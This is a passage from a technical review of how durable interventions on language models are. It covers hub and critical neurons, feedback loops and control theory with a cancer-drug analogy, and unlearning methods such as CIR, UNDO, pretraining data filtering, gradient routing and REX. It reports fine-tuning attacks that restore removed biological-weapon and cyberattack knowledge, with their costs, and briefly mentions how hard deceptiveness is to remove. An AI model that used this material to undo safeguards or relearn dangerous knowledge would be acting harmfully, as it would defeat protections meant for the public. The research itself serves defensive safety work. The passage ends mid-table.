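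He, Zhuo and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Graph Probing of Vision–Language Models*, found that zeroing the top 1% of neurons by total correlation also did more damage than zeroing the most active ones in models that read images and text. They say explicitly that their graphs don't show how the neurons are wired together. When they scaled a few hubs up or down, accuracy fell about equally in both directions, even for small changes. That makes these hubs poor targets for steering, which needs increases and decreases to move a behaviour in opposite directions.

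### A handful of critical neurons

Some neurons matter even more than these hubs. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, looked for them in 21 models with up to 72 billion parameters. They ranked neurons by how much their activations changed when they added random noise to the input, rather than by their connections. They then masked neurons in that order until perplexity rose at least tenfold. This took between 3 and 45 neurons, mostly in the outputs of MLP layers near the beginning or end of the network.

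The collapse is sudden. Qin and colleagues asked a 70-billion-parameter model for the capital of France. The probability of "Paris" was 74% with one critical neuron masked, 46% with two, and 0.0005% with all three. They also tried every combination of the four critical neurons in Llama-3.2-1B, whose normal perplexity is 17.9. Masking any three raised perplexity to at most 24.9, while masking all four raised it to about 1.6 million.

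Testing these neurons one at a time would badly underestimate their importance, as it does for attention heads that have backups. But removing the whole set is useless for changing a particular behaviour. With the set removed, three models with 70 to 72 billion parameters scored zero on all seven benchmarks, which covered knowledge, coding, mathematics and following instructions. Guessing would score above zero on the multiple-choice tests, so the models had evidently stopped giving usable answers.

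### Feature hubs in models of cells

Hubs defined by causal effects instead of correlations might be better targets. The most complete maps of such hubs come from Geneformer, a transformer that reads a cell's active genes instead of words. In *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Kendiukhov (2026) removed one SAE feature at a time and recorded which later features changed consistently by more than half a standard deviation. Each such change counts as a connection.

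The largest hub, a first-layer feature related to the organisation of a cell's Golgi apparatus, affected 8,028 later features. Some features near the output responded to as many as 93 of the 120 that Kendiukhov removed. But all 120 had a known biological meaning, so the search could have missed other hubs.

In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) traced all 4,065 active features at one layer. Half of them had 284 connections or fewer to the three later layers measured, while 72 features (1.8%) had more than 1,000. Eight of the 20 most connected features had no known biological meaning, which makes it hard to know what an intervention on them will change.

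Correlation might still be a way to find causal connections with little computation, but the first study provides little evidence for this. Kendiukhov found that 91% to 95% of the features affected by an ablation were also on a separate list of features that tend to be active together with earlier ones, and took this as support for both methods. However, those lists contained 89% to 95% of all the features in the layer, so a random selection would have overlapped with them about as much.

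The second study also removed related features together and compared the combined effect with the sum of their separate effects. The combined effect was 0.74 times the sum for pairs and 0.59 times the sum for groups of three, so three features that each have an effect of 1 would have a combined effect of about 1.8, not 3. Kendiukhov calls this redundancy, but backups produce the opposite pattern. Removing a component together with its backup does more damage than the sum of their separate effects, as it did for the name movers and their backups in GPT-2 small. In Geneformer, the first removal did most of the damage, which could happen if the features form a chain in which each depends on the one before it.

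Kendiukhov suggests that a model with so few hubs may be fragile to attacks on them. He did not test this by removing the hubs together and comparing the damage with the damage from removing other features.

### Selective targets and lasting effects

Most interventions on language models aim to change one behaviour and leave the rest alone. A highly connected node is a poor target because much else depends on it. Methods that ignore how connected a node is, or correct for it, give more selective results.

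Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, searched Llama-3.1-8B for groups of MLP neurons that work together. They linked two neurons if both were important for the same predictions more often than their individual frequencies would suggest. Without this correction, a neuron that matters for most prompts would be linked to almost everything. After sorting the neurons into groups, they also removed 17 "always on" neurons, which were among the most important for over 20% of prompts. They therefore did not test the most hub-like neurons as targets.

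One of the resulting communities makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". Of the 20,339 prompts on which the full community passed the causal tests, 99.7% ended in "an". Removing six of its neurons, spread over six layers, changed the prediction after "an" substantially, with a median KL divergence of 4.99. Removing six random neurons usually changed almost nothing. Removing only one of the community's six neurons also did little, so even here the researcher has to remove several together.

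This is good evidence of selectivity, but the researchers tested each community only on prompts where at least one of its neurons seemed important, so they could have missed side effects on other prompts. The communities also explained at least one layer's contribution for only 10.3% of new prompts.

Choosing neurons by their contribution to a subject can also make an intervention selective. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) selected the 0.1% of neurons in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct that contributed most to each type of task. Removing the language neurons cut accuracy by 19.6 percentage points on language tasks and by 0.4 points on others. The same pattern appeared for every type of task with three different ablation methods.

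None of these studies shows hub targeting that is both selective and durable. The damage from removing hubs lasts through a forward pass because later layers don't make up for it, but it isn't selective. The closest evidence on further training is that Qin and colleagues found the same critical neurons in models after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. This means the models still depend on those neurons, but it doesn't show whether a model could learn to work without them if training continued while they were masked.

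There is reason to expect a model to recover at least partly from losing a hub, because further training tends to restore whatever lowers the loss on the new data, and removing a hub raises the loss on almost any text. Removing neurons that matter only for a narrow behaviour raises the loss on unrelated text much less, so training on that text should restore less of what was lost. An experiment could test this by disabling equal numbers of hubs, behaviour-specific neurons and random neurons in copies of one model, then training all the copies on the same unrelated text.

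## Breaking feedback loops

Removing a hub damages whatever depends on it, but the rest of the system may still counteract the change. Another strategy from network research is to target the feedback loops that make this counteraction possible. In a feedback loop, a change in one node affects other nodes, which eventually affect the first node in turn.

### Loops that cancel and loops that hold

A negative feedback loop opposes the change that set it off. Liu and Barabási (2016), in *Control Principles of Complex Networks*, give the example of the governor on James Watt's steam engine. The engine spins a pair of balls around an axis. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and open valves that let steam escape, which lowers the pressure and slows the engine down.

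In a positive feedback loop, a change comes back with the same sign and adds to itself. For example, if a few worried customers withdraw their savings, the bank looks weaker and more customers withdraw theirs.

How strongly a negative loop resists a push depends on its gain, K, which is the size of the response that comes back for each unit of change. Suppose a researcher applies a constant push p to a node x, and the loop subtracts K units for every unit that x has moved. Once the system settles,

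x = p − Kx, so x = p/(1 + K)

A push of 10 moves x by 10 if there is no loop, by 5 if K is 1, by 2 if K is 4 and by 1 if K is 9. Breaking the loop restores the full 10. The formula assumes that the loop responds only to the current value of x. A loop that adds up past errors, like the integral term of a PID controller, can cancel a constant push completely.

Clamping a node means holding it at a chosen value whatever the rest of the system does. Its inputs no longer affect it, but it still affects the nodes it feeds into. If a researcher clamps x at 10, it stays at 10 for any value of K.

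Clamping x doesn't stop the rest of the loop from reacting. Suppose K is 4 because x drives a second node, y, to four times x's value, and y then subtracts that amount from x. If a researcher pushes x by 10 without clamping anything, x settles at 2 and y at 8. If the researcher clamps x at 10, y rises to 40, which could disturb anything else that depends on y. If the researcher pushes x by 10 and clamps y at 0, its value before the push, x moves by the full 10 and y doesn't move. The best node to clamp may therefore be the one that responds to the push. Likewise, a researcher has to hold counterweights in a forward pass at their intact output.

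For a positive loop the sign changes, and x settles at p/(1 − K). With K at 0.5, a push of 10 moves x by 20. If K is 1 or more, the change keeps growing until something else limits it, and the system can have several self-sustaining states. Suppose x becomes 1 at the next step if x plus any push is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise. Both 0 and 1 are then attractors. If x starts at 0, a push of 0.3 has no effect, but a push of 0.6 for a single step changes x to 1, and x stays there after the push ends because 1 is already above 0.5.

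A negative feedback loop gradually weakens an intervention for as long as the loop is intact. A positive loop can make a brief intervention permanent if the intervention is strong enough to reach the other state.

### A cancer drug that needed a second drug

About 10% of patients with metastatic colorectal cancer have a mutation in BRAF, a protein that relays growth signals inside the cell. The most common mutation leaves BRAF permanently switched on. BRAF activates a protein called MEK, MEK activates ERK, and ERK makes the cell divide. *Effective MAPK Inhibition is critical for therapeutic responses in colorectal cancer* (Ahronian and Corcoran, 2015) reports that drugs that block BRAF shrink 50% to 80% of BRAF-mutated melanomas but only about 5% of BRAF-mutated colorectal cancers. *BRAF-Mutated Colorectal Cancer* summarises a trial in which the BRAF drug vemurafenib produced a partial response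 in one of 21 patients.

The difference comes from a feedback loop through EGFR, a receptor on the cell surface that can start the same signal. *Molecular Targeting of EGFR, BRAF, and HER2 Signaling in Colorectal Cancer* explains that active ERK normally holds EGFR back. When a drug blocks BRAF, ERK becomes less active and stops suppressing EGFR, which restarts the signal. Corcoran (2012) reported in *Collaboration in Cancer Drug Trials, 2012 Chabner Colloquium* that EGFR does this through RAS and CRAF, two other proteins in the pathway. Corcoran also found that the drugs shut the pathway down completely in melanoma but only briefly in colorectal cancer.

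*Unresponsiveness of colon cancer to BRAF(V600E) inhibition through feedback activation of EGFR* (2012) gives causal evidence for this explanation. The researchers switched off signalling proteins in human cells to find which helped the cells survive a BRAF drug, and found EGFR. Blocking BRAF and EGFR together worked much better than blocking either alone, in cell cultures and in live animals. Melanoma cells have little EGFR, and adding it was enough to make them resistant to the drug.

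*Encorafenib Plus Cetuximab as a New Standard of Care* (Tabernero, Grothey and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial of the combination in 665 patients whose cancer had progressed after earlier treatment. The response rate in the table is the share of patients whose tumours shrank substantially or disappeared. Progression-free survival is the time before the cancer grew or the patient died.

| Targets blocked | Response rate | Median progression-free survival | Median survival |
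|---|---|---|---|
| EGFR (plus chemotherapy) | 1.8% | 1.5 months | 5.9 months |
| BRAF and EGFR | 19.5% | 4.3 months | 9.3 months |
| BRAF, EGFR and MEK | 26.8% | 4.5 months | 9.3 months |

No group in this trial received a BRAF drug alone, so the comparison with 5% is between trials with different patients and drugs. Encorafenib, the BRAF drug used here, also acts longer than the others, which may explain part of the improvement. Even so, 19.5% is well above the sum of the two separate rates, about 7%. In GPT-2 small, removing a component together with its backup also had a larger effect than the two separate removals added together.

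Blocking MEK as well raised the response rate but not survival, and added side effects. Guidelines now support blocking BRAF and EGFR in previously treated patients, according to *Real-World Evidence as a Driver of Precision Oncology and Personalized Therapeutic Sequencing*.

The two-drug combination helps, but usually only temporarily. Responses lasted a median of 5.5 months. Ahronian and Corcoran note that the first known mechanisms of resistance to such combinations all reactivate the same pathway. The drugs may break a fast loop inside the cell but leave a slower one, in which mutation and selection change the tumour over months. Language models also have a fast loop, through the text they write, and a slow one, through training, so training may undo an intervention that breaks the fast loop.

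### The feedback vertex set theorem

Doctors could break the EGFR loop because biologists had worked out how it operates. In many networks, researchers know which nodes affect which others but not how strongly or by what rule. Fiedler, Mochizuki and colleagues proved in 2013 that knowing these connections alone is enough to choose nodes that control the system.

The chosen nodes form a feedback vertex set, which contains at least one node from every loop. If A affects B, B affects C and C affects A, choosing any one of the three covers that loop. If two loops share a node, choosing that node covers both.

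Zañudo, Yang and Albert (2016), in *Structure-based control of complex networks with nonlinear dynamics*, set out the theorem for systems in which the value of each node changes at a rate

dxᵢ/dt = Fᵢ(xᵢ, inputs of node i, t)

The functions F can take almost any form, subject to three conditions:

- F and its first derivatives are continuous.
- Every node decays, which means that raising its own value while its inputs stay the same makes it grow more slowly or fall faster. A node that promotes itself counts as a loop of its own and has to be in the set.
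- All values stay within fixed bounds.

Suppose two copies of the system start from different points, and the nodes in some set J gradually come to agree across the copies. The theorem is that all the other nodes must then come to agree too, for every permitted choice of F, if and only if J is a feedback vertex set.

To steer the system to a desired attractor, a researcher records the values that the nodes in the set take in that attractor, then imposes them on the running system. The remaining nodes contain no loop, so they can be ordered so that each depends only on the imposed values and earlier nodes. In the loop of A, B and C, let dB/dt = A − B and dC/dt = 3B − C. If the researcher holds A at 2, B settles at 2 wherever it started, and C then settles at 6. If A were not held, C could change it and move the system to a different state.

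This kind of control cannot create new states, so the target must be one that the system can already settle into by itself. If that state is stable, the system will stay there after the researcher stops intervening.

Liu and Barabási describe a test on a 21-node model of the daily rhythm in mice. The model has two stable rhythms, and imposing the values of seven nodes moved it from either one to the other. Imposing values on the same nodes could also drive the model into an unstable rhythm, though a small disturbance would presumably end that rhythm once the control stopped.

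The full set is necessary only if the method has to work for every possible F. A particular system may need fewer nodes. Zañudo and colleagues report that five of the seven were enough in the mouse model. In their own tests on a model of how fruit fly embryos form segments, the general method required 52 nodes, but 16 were enough.

Zañudo and colleagues also extended the theorem to source nodes, which have no inputs. The original version assumed that sources settle into a single state and need no control, but a source can represent an outside signal that may determine which attractors exist. The researcher therefore has to fix every source at its value in the target attractor, as well as control the feedback vertex set. In a chain with no loops, only the first node needs control.

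The share of nodes that must be controlled varies greatly between real networks. It was 1% to 18% in gene regulation networks, including source nodes. It was 87% in a network of 77 people in a manufacturing organisation, because about 80% of the links had a matching link in the other direction, and each such pair forms a loop.

These figures don't measure how hard a network is to control in general. Structural controllability, an older method that assumes linear dynamics and aims to make any state reachable, requires controlling at least 75% of the nodes in the gene networks and about 1% in the organisation. Zañudo and colleagues warn against applying either method to systems that don't meet its assumptions.

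### One node that decides a cell's fate

A feedback vertex set can still be too large to use, because it often contains ten or more nodes and experimenters can usually manipulate only one to three in a cell. In *Structure-based approach to identifying small sets of driver nodes in biological networks*, Newby, Zañudo and Albert (2021) looked for ways to choose the few most useful nodes.

Their main example is a leukaemia in which immune cells called T cells survive when they should die. In a simplified model, every node is either on or off, and the cell ends up in one of two attractors, survival or death. One feedback vertex set consists of S1P, a signalling molecule, and FLIP, a protein that blocks cell death. Controlling both can produce either outcome, as expected from the theorem.

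By itself, holding S1P off always leads to cell death, and holding it on always leads to survival. Holding FLIP on or off leaves both outcomes possible and doesn't fix the state of any other node. Both nodes are on feedback loops, but under this model's rules only the loops through S1P determine whether the cell lives or dies.

The full model has 60 nodes, and its feedback vertex sets each contain 12 of them. Newby and colleagues ran the model from random starting states and counted how often the node for cell death ended up switched on.

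| Nodes held fixed | Runs ending in cell death |
|---|---|
| None | 56% |
| FLIP off | 56% |
| S1P off | 100% |
| NFKB off | 90% |
| NFKB off, S1P off | 84% |
| NFKB on, S1P off | 100% |

Turning off NFKB, another protein in the network, helps on its own, though less than turning off S1P. Combining the two works less well than turning off S1P alone, because NFKB affects which nodes determine the cell's fate. A group around S1P does so while NFKB is on, but a different group takes over when NFKB is off, and S1P no longer determines the outcome.

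NFKB is on in all of the model's natural attractors. Holding it off therefore pushes the cell into states it would not otherwise settle into, and the theorem does not cover those states. Holding NFKB on and S1P off matches the natural death state, and the model reached that state almost every time.

### Which loop-breaking nodes control the most

Newby and colleagues then asked whether they could have identified S1P in advance from the map of connections. In four models of cells, with 28 to 60 nodes each, they tested sets of one, two or three nodes drawn from feedback vertex sets. They scored each set on "to control", which measures how much more often the system reaches the attractors that match the imposed values, and "away control", which measures how much less often it reaches the others.

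Suppose 60% of runs reach the target without intervention and 40% end elsewhere. If an intervention raises the share reaching the target to 90%, "to control" is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. If 60% still reach the target, but only 10% end where the other 40% did and 30% end in a new state, "to control" is 0 and "away control" is 0.75. Newby and colleagues counted a set as successful if its best intervention scored above 0.9.

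They compared seven measures that use only the map of connections. Two are standard centrality measures, and two others estimate how much each set of nodes contributes to loops. To compute the latter two, they removed the whole feedback vertex set, put the chosen nodes back, and either counted the positive loops that returned or measured the largest group of nodes that could all reach one another.

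The last three measures follow influence as it spreads. In modified PRINCE, a chosen node passes influence along its connections, with some loss at each step, and every receiving node averages over its inputs. Ignoring the loss, a node with ten targets that each have ten inputs passes on 10 × 1/10 = 1 unit in the first step. A node with three targets that have no other input passes on 3 units, although it has fewer connections. The original PRINCE also divides influence among a node's targets. CheiRank scores nodes by how often a random walk that follows connections backwards reaches them.

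The table shows how often each measure was a good predictor across 12 cases (four models at three set sizes each) and its average rank among the seven measures, where 1 is best.

| Measure | To control: good predictor | To control: average rank | Away control: good predictor | Away control: average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of outgoing connections | 50% | 4.58 | 67% | 3.33 |
| Closeness to other nodes | 42% | 4.29 | 58% | 4.38 |
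| PRINCE | 58% | 2.83 | 67% | 3.08 |
| Modified PRINCE | 67% | 2.92 | 83% | 2.46 |
| CheiRank | 58% | 3.50 | 83% | 2.71 |
| Number of positive loops | 25% | 4.33 | 58% | 5.04 |
| Size of the looped group | 42% | 4.38 | 42% | 6.04 |

The measures of spreading influence did best overall and the loop measures did worst. This is clearest for "away" control. For "to" control, the number of outgoing connections had a slightly worse average rank than either loop measure. With only 12 cases, a difference of 8 percentage points is a single case, and the three set sizes from one model aren't independent.

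Every candidate already belonged to a feedback vertex set, so the researchers had used the information about loops before the comparison began. Newby and colleagues suggest that this is why counting loops again added so little. The comparison therefore doesn't show that loops are unimportant.

The sign of a loop also matters. In the leukaemia model, CheiRank placed the protein JAK fourth among all nodes, but most of the sets it wrongly rated highly contained JAK. JAK belongs to a negative loop of two nodes, which doesn't help hold the cell in a particular state. PRINCE, which accounts for whether each connection is positive or negative, placed JAK fifteenth.

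Even the best measures can underrate an important node. In a model of DNA repair, a node called ICL was crucial for reaching the right attractor, yet it scored lowest of all the single nodes that could distinguish between the attractors. When the researchers picked pairs of nodes using a strict cut-off on all three spreading measures, every pair for this model failed on "to control".

In most cases, sets that scored well on the spreading measures succeeded more often than random sets from the feedback vertex set, and much more often than random sets from the whole network. This suggests that choosing nodes from a feedback vertex set helps. But most random nodes aren't hubs, so the study doesn't compare targeting loops with targeting hubs. A direct comparison would test the most connected nodes in the whole network against the same number of loop-breaking nodes with high influence.

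### The loops in a language model

Zañudo et al. and Newby et al. studied cells, food webs, social networks and other systems, but not language models. Applying their results to language models is therefore an inference based on how those models are built.

A forward pass has no cycles, so its feedback vertex set is empty. Its sources are the input tokens and any steering vector a researcher adds. With the weights fixed, these determine every activation, so the theorem adds nothing new here, but it is a reason to consider intervening on the input. That fits the earlier finding that an added instruction changed Llama-3.3-70B's restart rate far more than ablating features did, though that experiment wasn't designed to test this idea.

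During generation, a language model has a feedback loop through the text it writes. If we treat each layer as one node that holds its activations at every position so far, the sampled token is the only path from the top of the network back to the bottom. The token alone is therefore a feedback vertex set (a set of nodes whose removal breaks every loop), however many layers and heads the model has. Diffusion language models such as LLaDA also have a loop through their text, since each round reads what earlier rounds filled in.

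The gain calculation also applies to this loop. In the earlier example, a sentence that followed an on-topic one had a 60% chance of being off-topic under steering. If the chance after an off-topic sentence is 30 percentage points lower, the loop is negative with a gain of 0.3, and the off-topic share settles at 0.6/1.3 = 46%. If it is 30 points higher, the loop is positive and the share settles at 0.6/0.7 = 86%. A researcher could estimate the gain for a real model by giving the steered model on-topic and off-topic text and counting how often its next sentence is off-topic in each case.

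Controlling every token would mean writing the whole answer, which defeats the purpose of using a model. A developer could instead control only the text that keeps the loop going. Off-topic openings alone were enough to make unsteered models restart, so deleting an off-topic sentence before the model generates the next one might stop the drift from continuing. A developer who wants steering to last could discard a sentence that begins a restart and sample another. Either approach would break the feedback loop in the text without affecting the damping inside each forward pass.

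Training has a feedback loop that runs through the gradients. In ordinary fine-tuning, the data come from outside and act as a source. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on text it has written, so the data are part of a second loop.

The loop through gradients is much harder to break than the loop through text, because it connects almost all of the weights. Suppose a model's output is the sum of two weights, w₁ + w₂. The model is trained to output 3, and the weights start at 2 and 1. A researcher removes some knowledge by setting w₁ to 0, which lowers the output to 1. Further training raises both weights equally until they are 1 and 2, and the output is back at 3. If the researcher freezes w₁ at 0, training raises w₂ to 3, and the output returns to 3 even though the edit is still in place.

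The two weights form a loop because each one changes the error that the other responds to. If every pair of nodes in a network forms such a loop, a feedback vertex set has to include all the nodes but one. Breaking all the loops this way would mean freezing nearly the whole model, which would effectively stop its training.

Even controlling a complete feedback vertex set would not make the removal last in this example, because such control can only choose among states where the system would settle anyway, and all of those states have an output of 3. The researcher would have to change the data or the loss so that training also settles in states without the knowledge.

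A weight whose input is inactive on all the new data gets no gradient, so it behaves like a source node and stays outside the feedback loop even if it isn't frozen. Pruning weights that respond mainly to the forgotten text can therefore break the loop for that knowledge while the rest of the model continues to learn.

### Where the theorem's conditions fail

The theorem doesn't guarantee any of this for language models, because they violate several of its conditions. It describes a fixed number of nodes that change continuously. During generation, the text grows with every token, the tokens are discrete, and the model usually chooses them at random. Earlier tokens also remain in the input without decaying until they fall outside the model's context window.

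Discrete values may be the least serious of these problems. Zañudo and colleagues note that a network of on-off nodes also has only one attractor when it has no loops, so the method still works for networks of on-off nodes if the controlled nodes keep constant values in the target state.

The guarantee is also about the long run, and most answers end well before then. A model that repeats the same sentence indefinitely has probably reached something like an attractor, but it may never reach one during an ordinary answer that returns to its topic and then stops.

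Training breaks the theorem's conditions differently. It proceeds in separate steps on randomly chosen data and usually stops before the weights have settled. The decay condition can also fail, because at some points raising a weight slightly makes the gradient push it up further, so the weight forms a loop on its own. The theorem also requires the system to end up within a bounded region, but in the example with two weights, every pair that adds up to 3 is a resting point, and these pairs form an infinite line.

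A more practical difficulty is knowing what values to impose. In the mouse model, researchers could run the equations and read off the values for the desired rhythm. For unlearning, the corresponding values would be the weights of a model that had never seen the data, and a developer who had those weights could use that model instead. Steering vectors and weight edits only approximate the desired state, and the theorem doesn't predict what happens when the imposed values are slightly wrong.

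## Removing knowledge by changing the training itself

Freezing most of a model's weights would protect an edit from later training, but it would also stop the model from learning. Other methods change what training stores in the weights. Some make unlearning more selective, so that later training has little damage to repair. Others prevent the model from ever learning the unwanted knowledge, or confine that knowledge to parts of the model that the developer can delete.

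### Leaving shared directions out of the update

An unlearning update changes each weight in proportion to the activation of its input, so it also affects other text that activates the same inputs. Suppose a layer's input has three directions, which stand for "a capital city comes next", "France" and "Spain". A sentence about France's capital has activations (3, 1, 0), and one about Spain's has (3, 0, 1). An update computed from the sentence about France is proportional to (3, 1, 0). Its effect on a sentence is the dot product with that sentence's activations, which is 10 for France and 9 for Spain. Unlearning "Paris" therefore also suppresses "Madrid", 90% as strongly. If the researcher first removes the shared direction, the update is (0, 1, 0), and its effect is 1 for France and 0 for Spain.

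Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, measured 84% for the same pair of facts in a real model. CIR finds the average activation entering each MLP layer and the 24 directions along which these activations vary most. It treats these directions as shared, because a direction common to many texts is unlikely to be specific to one fact. It removes them from the activations, removes 36 directions from the gradients in the same way, and computes the update from what is left.

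The choice of loss also matters. When Sondej and Yang penalised the probability of the answer, the model stopped producing it but could still recognise it among several options. They got better results by penalising MLP outputs that still resembled the original ones.

They tested CIR on Llama-3.1-8B with questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of knowledge related to biological weapons and cyberattacks. After unlearning, they fine-tuned the model for 100 passes through 80% of the facts and tested it on the other 20%. As in Deeb and Roger's test, the fine-tuning data did not contain the tested facts.

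Their most useful finding is a point at which to stop unlearning, when the model's loss on retained text has risen by 0.1%. Fine-tuning usually reversed the unlearning done after that point, but not the unlearning done before it. In 50 runs, they recorded the model's accuracy on the forgotten facts at that point, continued unlearning, and then fine-tuned the model. Accuracy rose again, but never above the recorded level. This fits the earlier explanation that training restores knowledge while repairing damage to other abilities.

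Sondej and Yang found the 0.1% limit by trial and error, as the highest limit at which the pattern held, so it may not apply to other models or data. The limit also doesn't make older methods effective, since they lowered accuracy by at most 1 percentage point before reaching it.

Even when the older methods were allowed 3% disruption, CIR reduced accuracy after fine-tuning 80 times as much as the best of them on biology and 30 times as much on cybersecurity. These ratios are large mainly because the older methods barely lowered it. Accuracy can't fall by more than 100 points, so a ratio of 80 means the best older method lowered it by at most 1.25 points.

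CIR needs only one to two seconds of GPU time per fact, but someone has to list the facts. Sondej and Yang estimate that covering all dangerous biology and cybersecurity would take orders of magnitude more facts. The developer may also have to repeat the work in other languages. In a separate comparison, the update for the English sentence about Paris matched the update for the German version by 54% and the Portuguese by only 4%. Tendencies such as deceptiveness are even harder to remove, because the directions behind them may be common across many texts, and CIR deliberately leaves common directions alone.

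### Copying the behaviour into new weights

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce another model's output probabilities. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) used distillation to test whether unlearning could work by correcting a model's outputs alone. They trained one small model on both English and Korean, and another, the teacher, only on English. They then trained two students to match the teacher, one starting from the bilingual model and the other from random weights.

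Both students ended up producing almost the same outputs as the teacher. But when Lee and colleagues fine-tuned them on Korean for 500 steps, the student that had started from the bilingual model learned it much faster. The other was about as slow as the teacher. The same happened with arithmetic, where the teacher had never learned multiplication or division. Since the students behaved alike before the fine-tuning, the difference must come from what the faster student had kept in its weights.

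A developer normally has no such teacher, so Lee and colleagues used an unlearned model instead. A student with random starting weights copied its behaviour but acquired much less of the hidden knowledge, and relearned more slowly than the unlearned model did. The quality of the unlearning still matters. In the arithmetic test, distillation helped less when the teacher had been unlearned with RMU, which balanced forgetting against keeping other abilities less well than the best method did.

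Training a student from scratch is expensive. A cheaper version, called UNDO, starts from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

new weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + αβ × random weights

With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, for example, each weight keeps 40% of its value and gains 6% of a random one. Distillation then repairs the damage. A larger α slows relearning but lengthens the repair. In the Korean test, an α of 0.2 helped, while arithmetic needed at least 0.55. At its strongest, UNDO matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, while using 60% to 80% of the computation and needing labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

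The results were weaker on an existing model, Gemma-2-2B. UNDO slowed relearning of WMDP knowledge across seven kinds of attack, but MMLU scores fell by an average of 4.88%, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they distilled for too short a time, since they used only 0.015% as much data as the original pretraining. UNDO makes most sense for a developer who already plans to distil a model so that it takes less compute to run, because unlearning the teacher first then adds little compute.

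### Filtering the pretraining data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how well filtering lasts by pretraining several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each. They used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents related to biological threats, then flagged any pretraining document containing at least two of these terms.

Their strict filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining set. A weaker filter used a trained classifier in the last stage of training to decide which flagged documents to keep, which roughly halved the share removed from that stage's data. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

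They then fine-tuned the models on the biological-threat documents for 10,000 steps (about 305 million tokens). The filtered models resisted this far better than models with safeguards added after pretraining, which typically fail within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text did not improve the filtered models' knowledge of biological threats, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, an unlearning method that pushes the activations on harmful text away from their original directions.

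The Wikipedia result is the better evidence that the knowledge was absent. Fine-tuning on the threat documents can teach the subject from scratch, so it measures how long new learning takes. The whole attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, which a determined attacker could easily afford. O'Brien and colleagues think good training data would be the larger obstacle. They note that WMDP, which deliberately covers only fairly harmless knowledge, cost over $200,000 to make.

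Filtering seems to work less well for tendencies than for facts. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that other researchers had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text, and these did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien's team suggests this is because precise facts come from a small share of documents, while a model can pick up rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests from much more of its data. The team also tried adding false information about biological threats to the training data, but found no convincing benefit over filtering alone.

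The main drawback is that the developer has to choose which subjects to remove before pretraining. If another subject turns out to be dangerous later, removing it this way means training a new model. The filter also has to catch nearly every document on the chosen subjects, because the model learns from any that get through.

### Sending knowledge to removable weights

Gradient routing keeps the dangerous text in the training data but controls which weights learn from it. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues do this in *Gradient Routing* (2024) by multiplying the gradients by a mask that depends on the data. To unlearn, they add extra neurons to a model, direct learning from the labelled text mainly into those neurons, and delete them after training.

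The first tests of durability were small. Cloud and colleagues trained a 28-million-parameter model on children's stories and used gradient routing to try to remove what it had learned from stories about forests and trees. When only some of these stories were labelled, gradient routing beat data filtering, even after retraining on 64 of the stories. When all of them were labelled, filtering was more robust, and gradient routing did about as well as RMU after a correction for general damage to the model.

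In a larger model, with 0.7 billion parameters, they routed 20 words related to virology. Deleting the chosen neurons damaged the model's predictions on ordinary text as well as virology, so they repaired the model with 32 steps of training. They then retrained it on two virology documents for 20 steps. The loss on virology was still 0.18 above its original value, compared with 0.03 on ordinary text. This shows that the removal was somewhat selective, but retraining on only two documents is a weak attack.

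Shilov and colleagues, whose Wikipedia models appeared earlier as a baseline for relearning, made the separation stricter. They handle three kinds of text differently:

- Text labelled as biology updates only the removable weights.
- Text labelled as safe passes through the model with the removable weights switched off, so the rest must learn to work without them.
- Unlabelled text can update everything.

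After deleting the removable weights, they fine-tuned the model on an even mixture of biology and other text. It took 350 steps, including 92 million tokens of biology, to match an ordinary model's biology performance. The most strictly filtered model, whose training data also excluded neighbouring subjects such as medicine and chemistry, took equally long. Training with removable weights required 5% to 6% more pretraining computation to reach the same general performance.

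Unlabelled text does less harm with this method than with filtering. Once the removable weights have become good at a subject, they handle much of the unlabelled text about it too, so the other weights have less to learn. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. Shilov and colleagues measured it in a 64-million-parameter model of English and Spanish, with 144 million tokens of Spanish left unlabelled. After the deletion, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model would be after training on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. Less leaked into the other weights in larger models, though the largest model in this comparison was still tiny.

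*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) extends the idea to several subjects. Each subject has its own removable module, and the developer chooses which modules to switch on for a given user. One such model performed about as well as five separate models trained on differently filtered data. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies routing to behaviour in already pretrained models. The method freezes the original weights and routes learning into adapters, which are small sets of added weights. The experiments used models with 8 billion parameters for reinforcement learning and 32 billion for supervised fine-tuning.

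### Moving knowledge that a model already has

Most gradient routing keeps knowledge from settling in the main weights during training, so it can't remove what a finished model has already learned. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces REX, a method meant to move existing knowledge instead. REX works on mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many small MLPs called experts.

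REX adds eight new experts to every such layer, copied from the experts that the model uses more for dangerous text than for general text. It then weakens the originals and continues training. During this training, dangerous text updates only the new experts, and the model processes general text without them. Finally, REX deletes the new experts and uses RMU to remove the dangerous knowledge that remains.

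To test durability, they fine-tuned each model on 250 million tokens of general instructions, with life-science material removed. The table shows accuracy on the biology part of WMDP, where random guessing scores 25%.

| Model | Original | RMU: before fine-tuning | RMU: after | REX: before fine-tuning | REX: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
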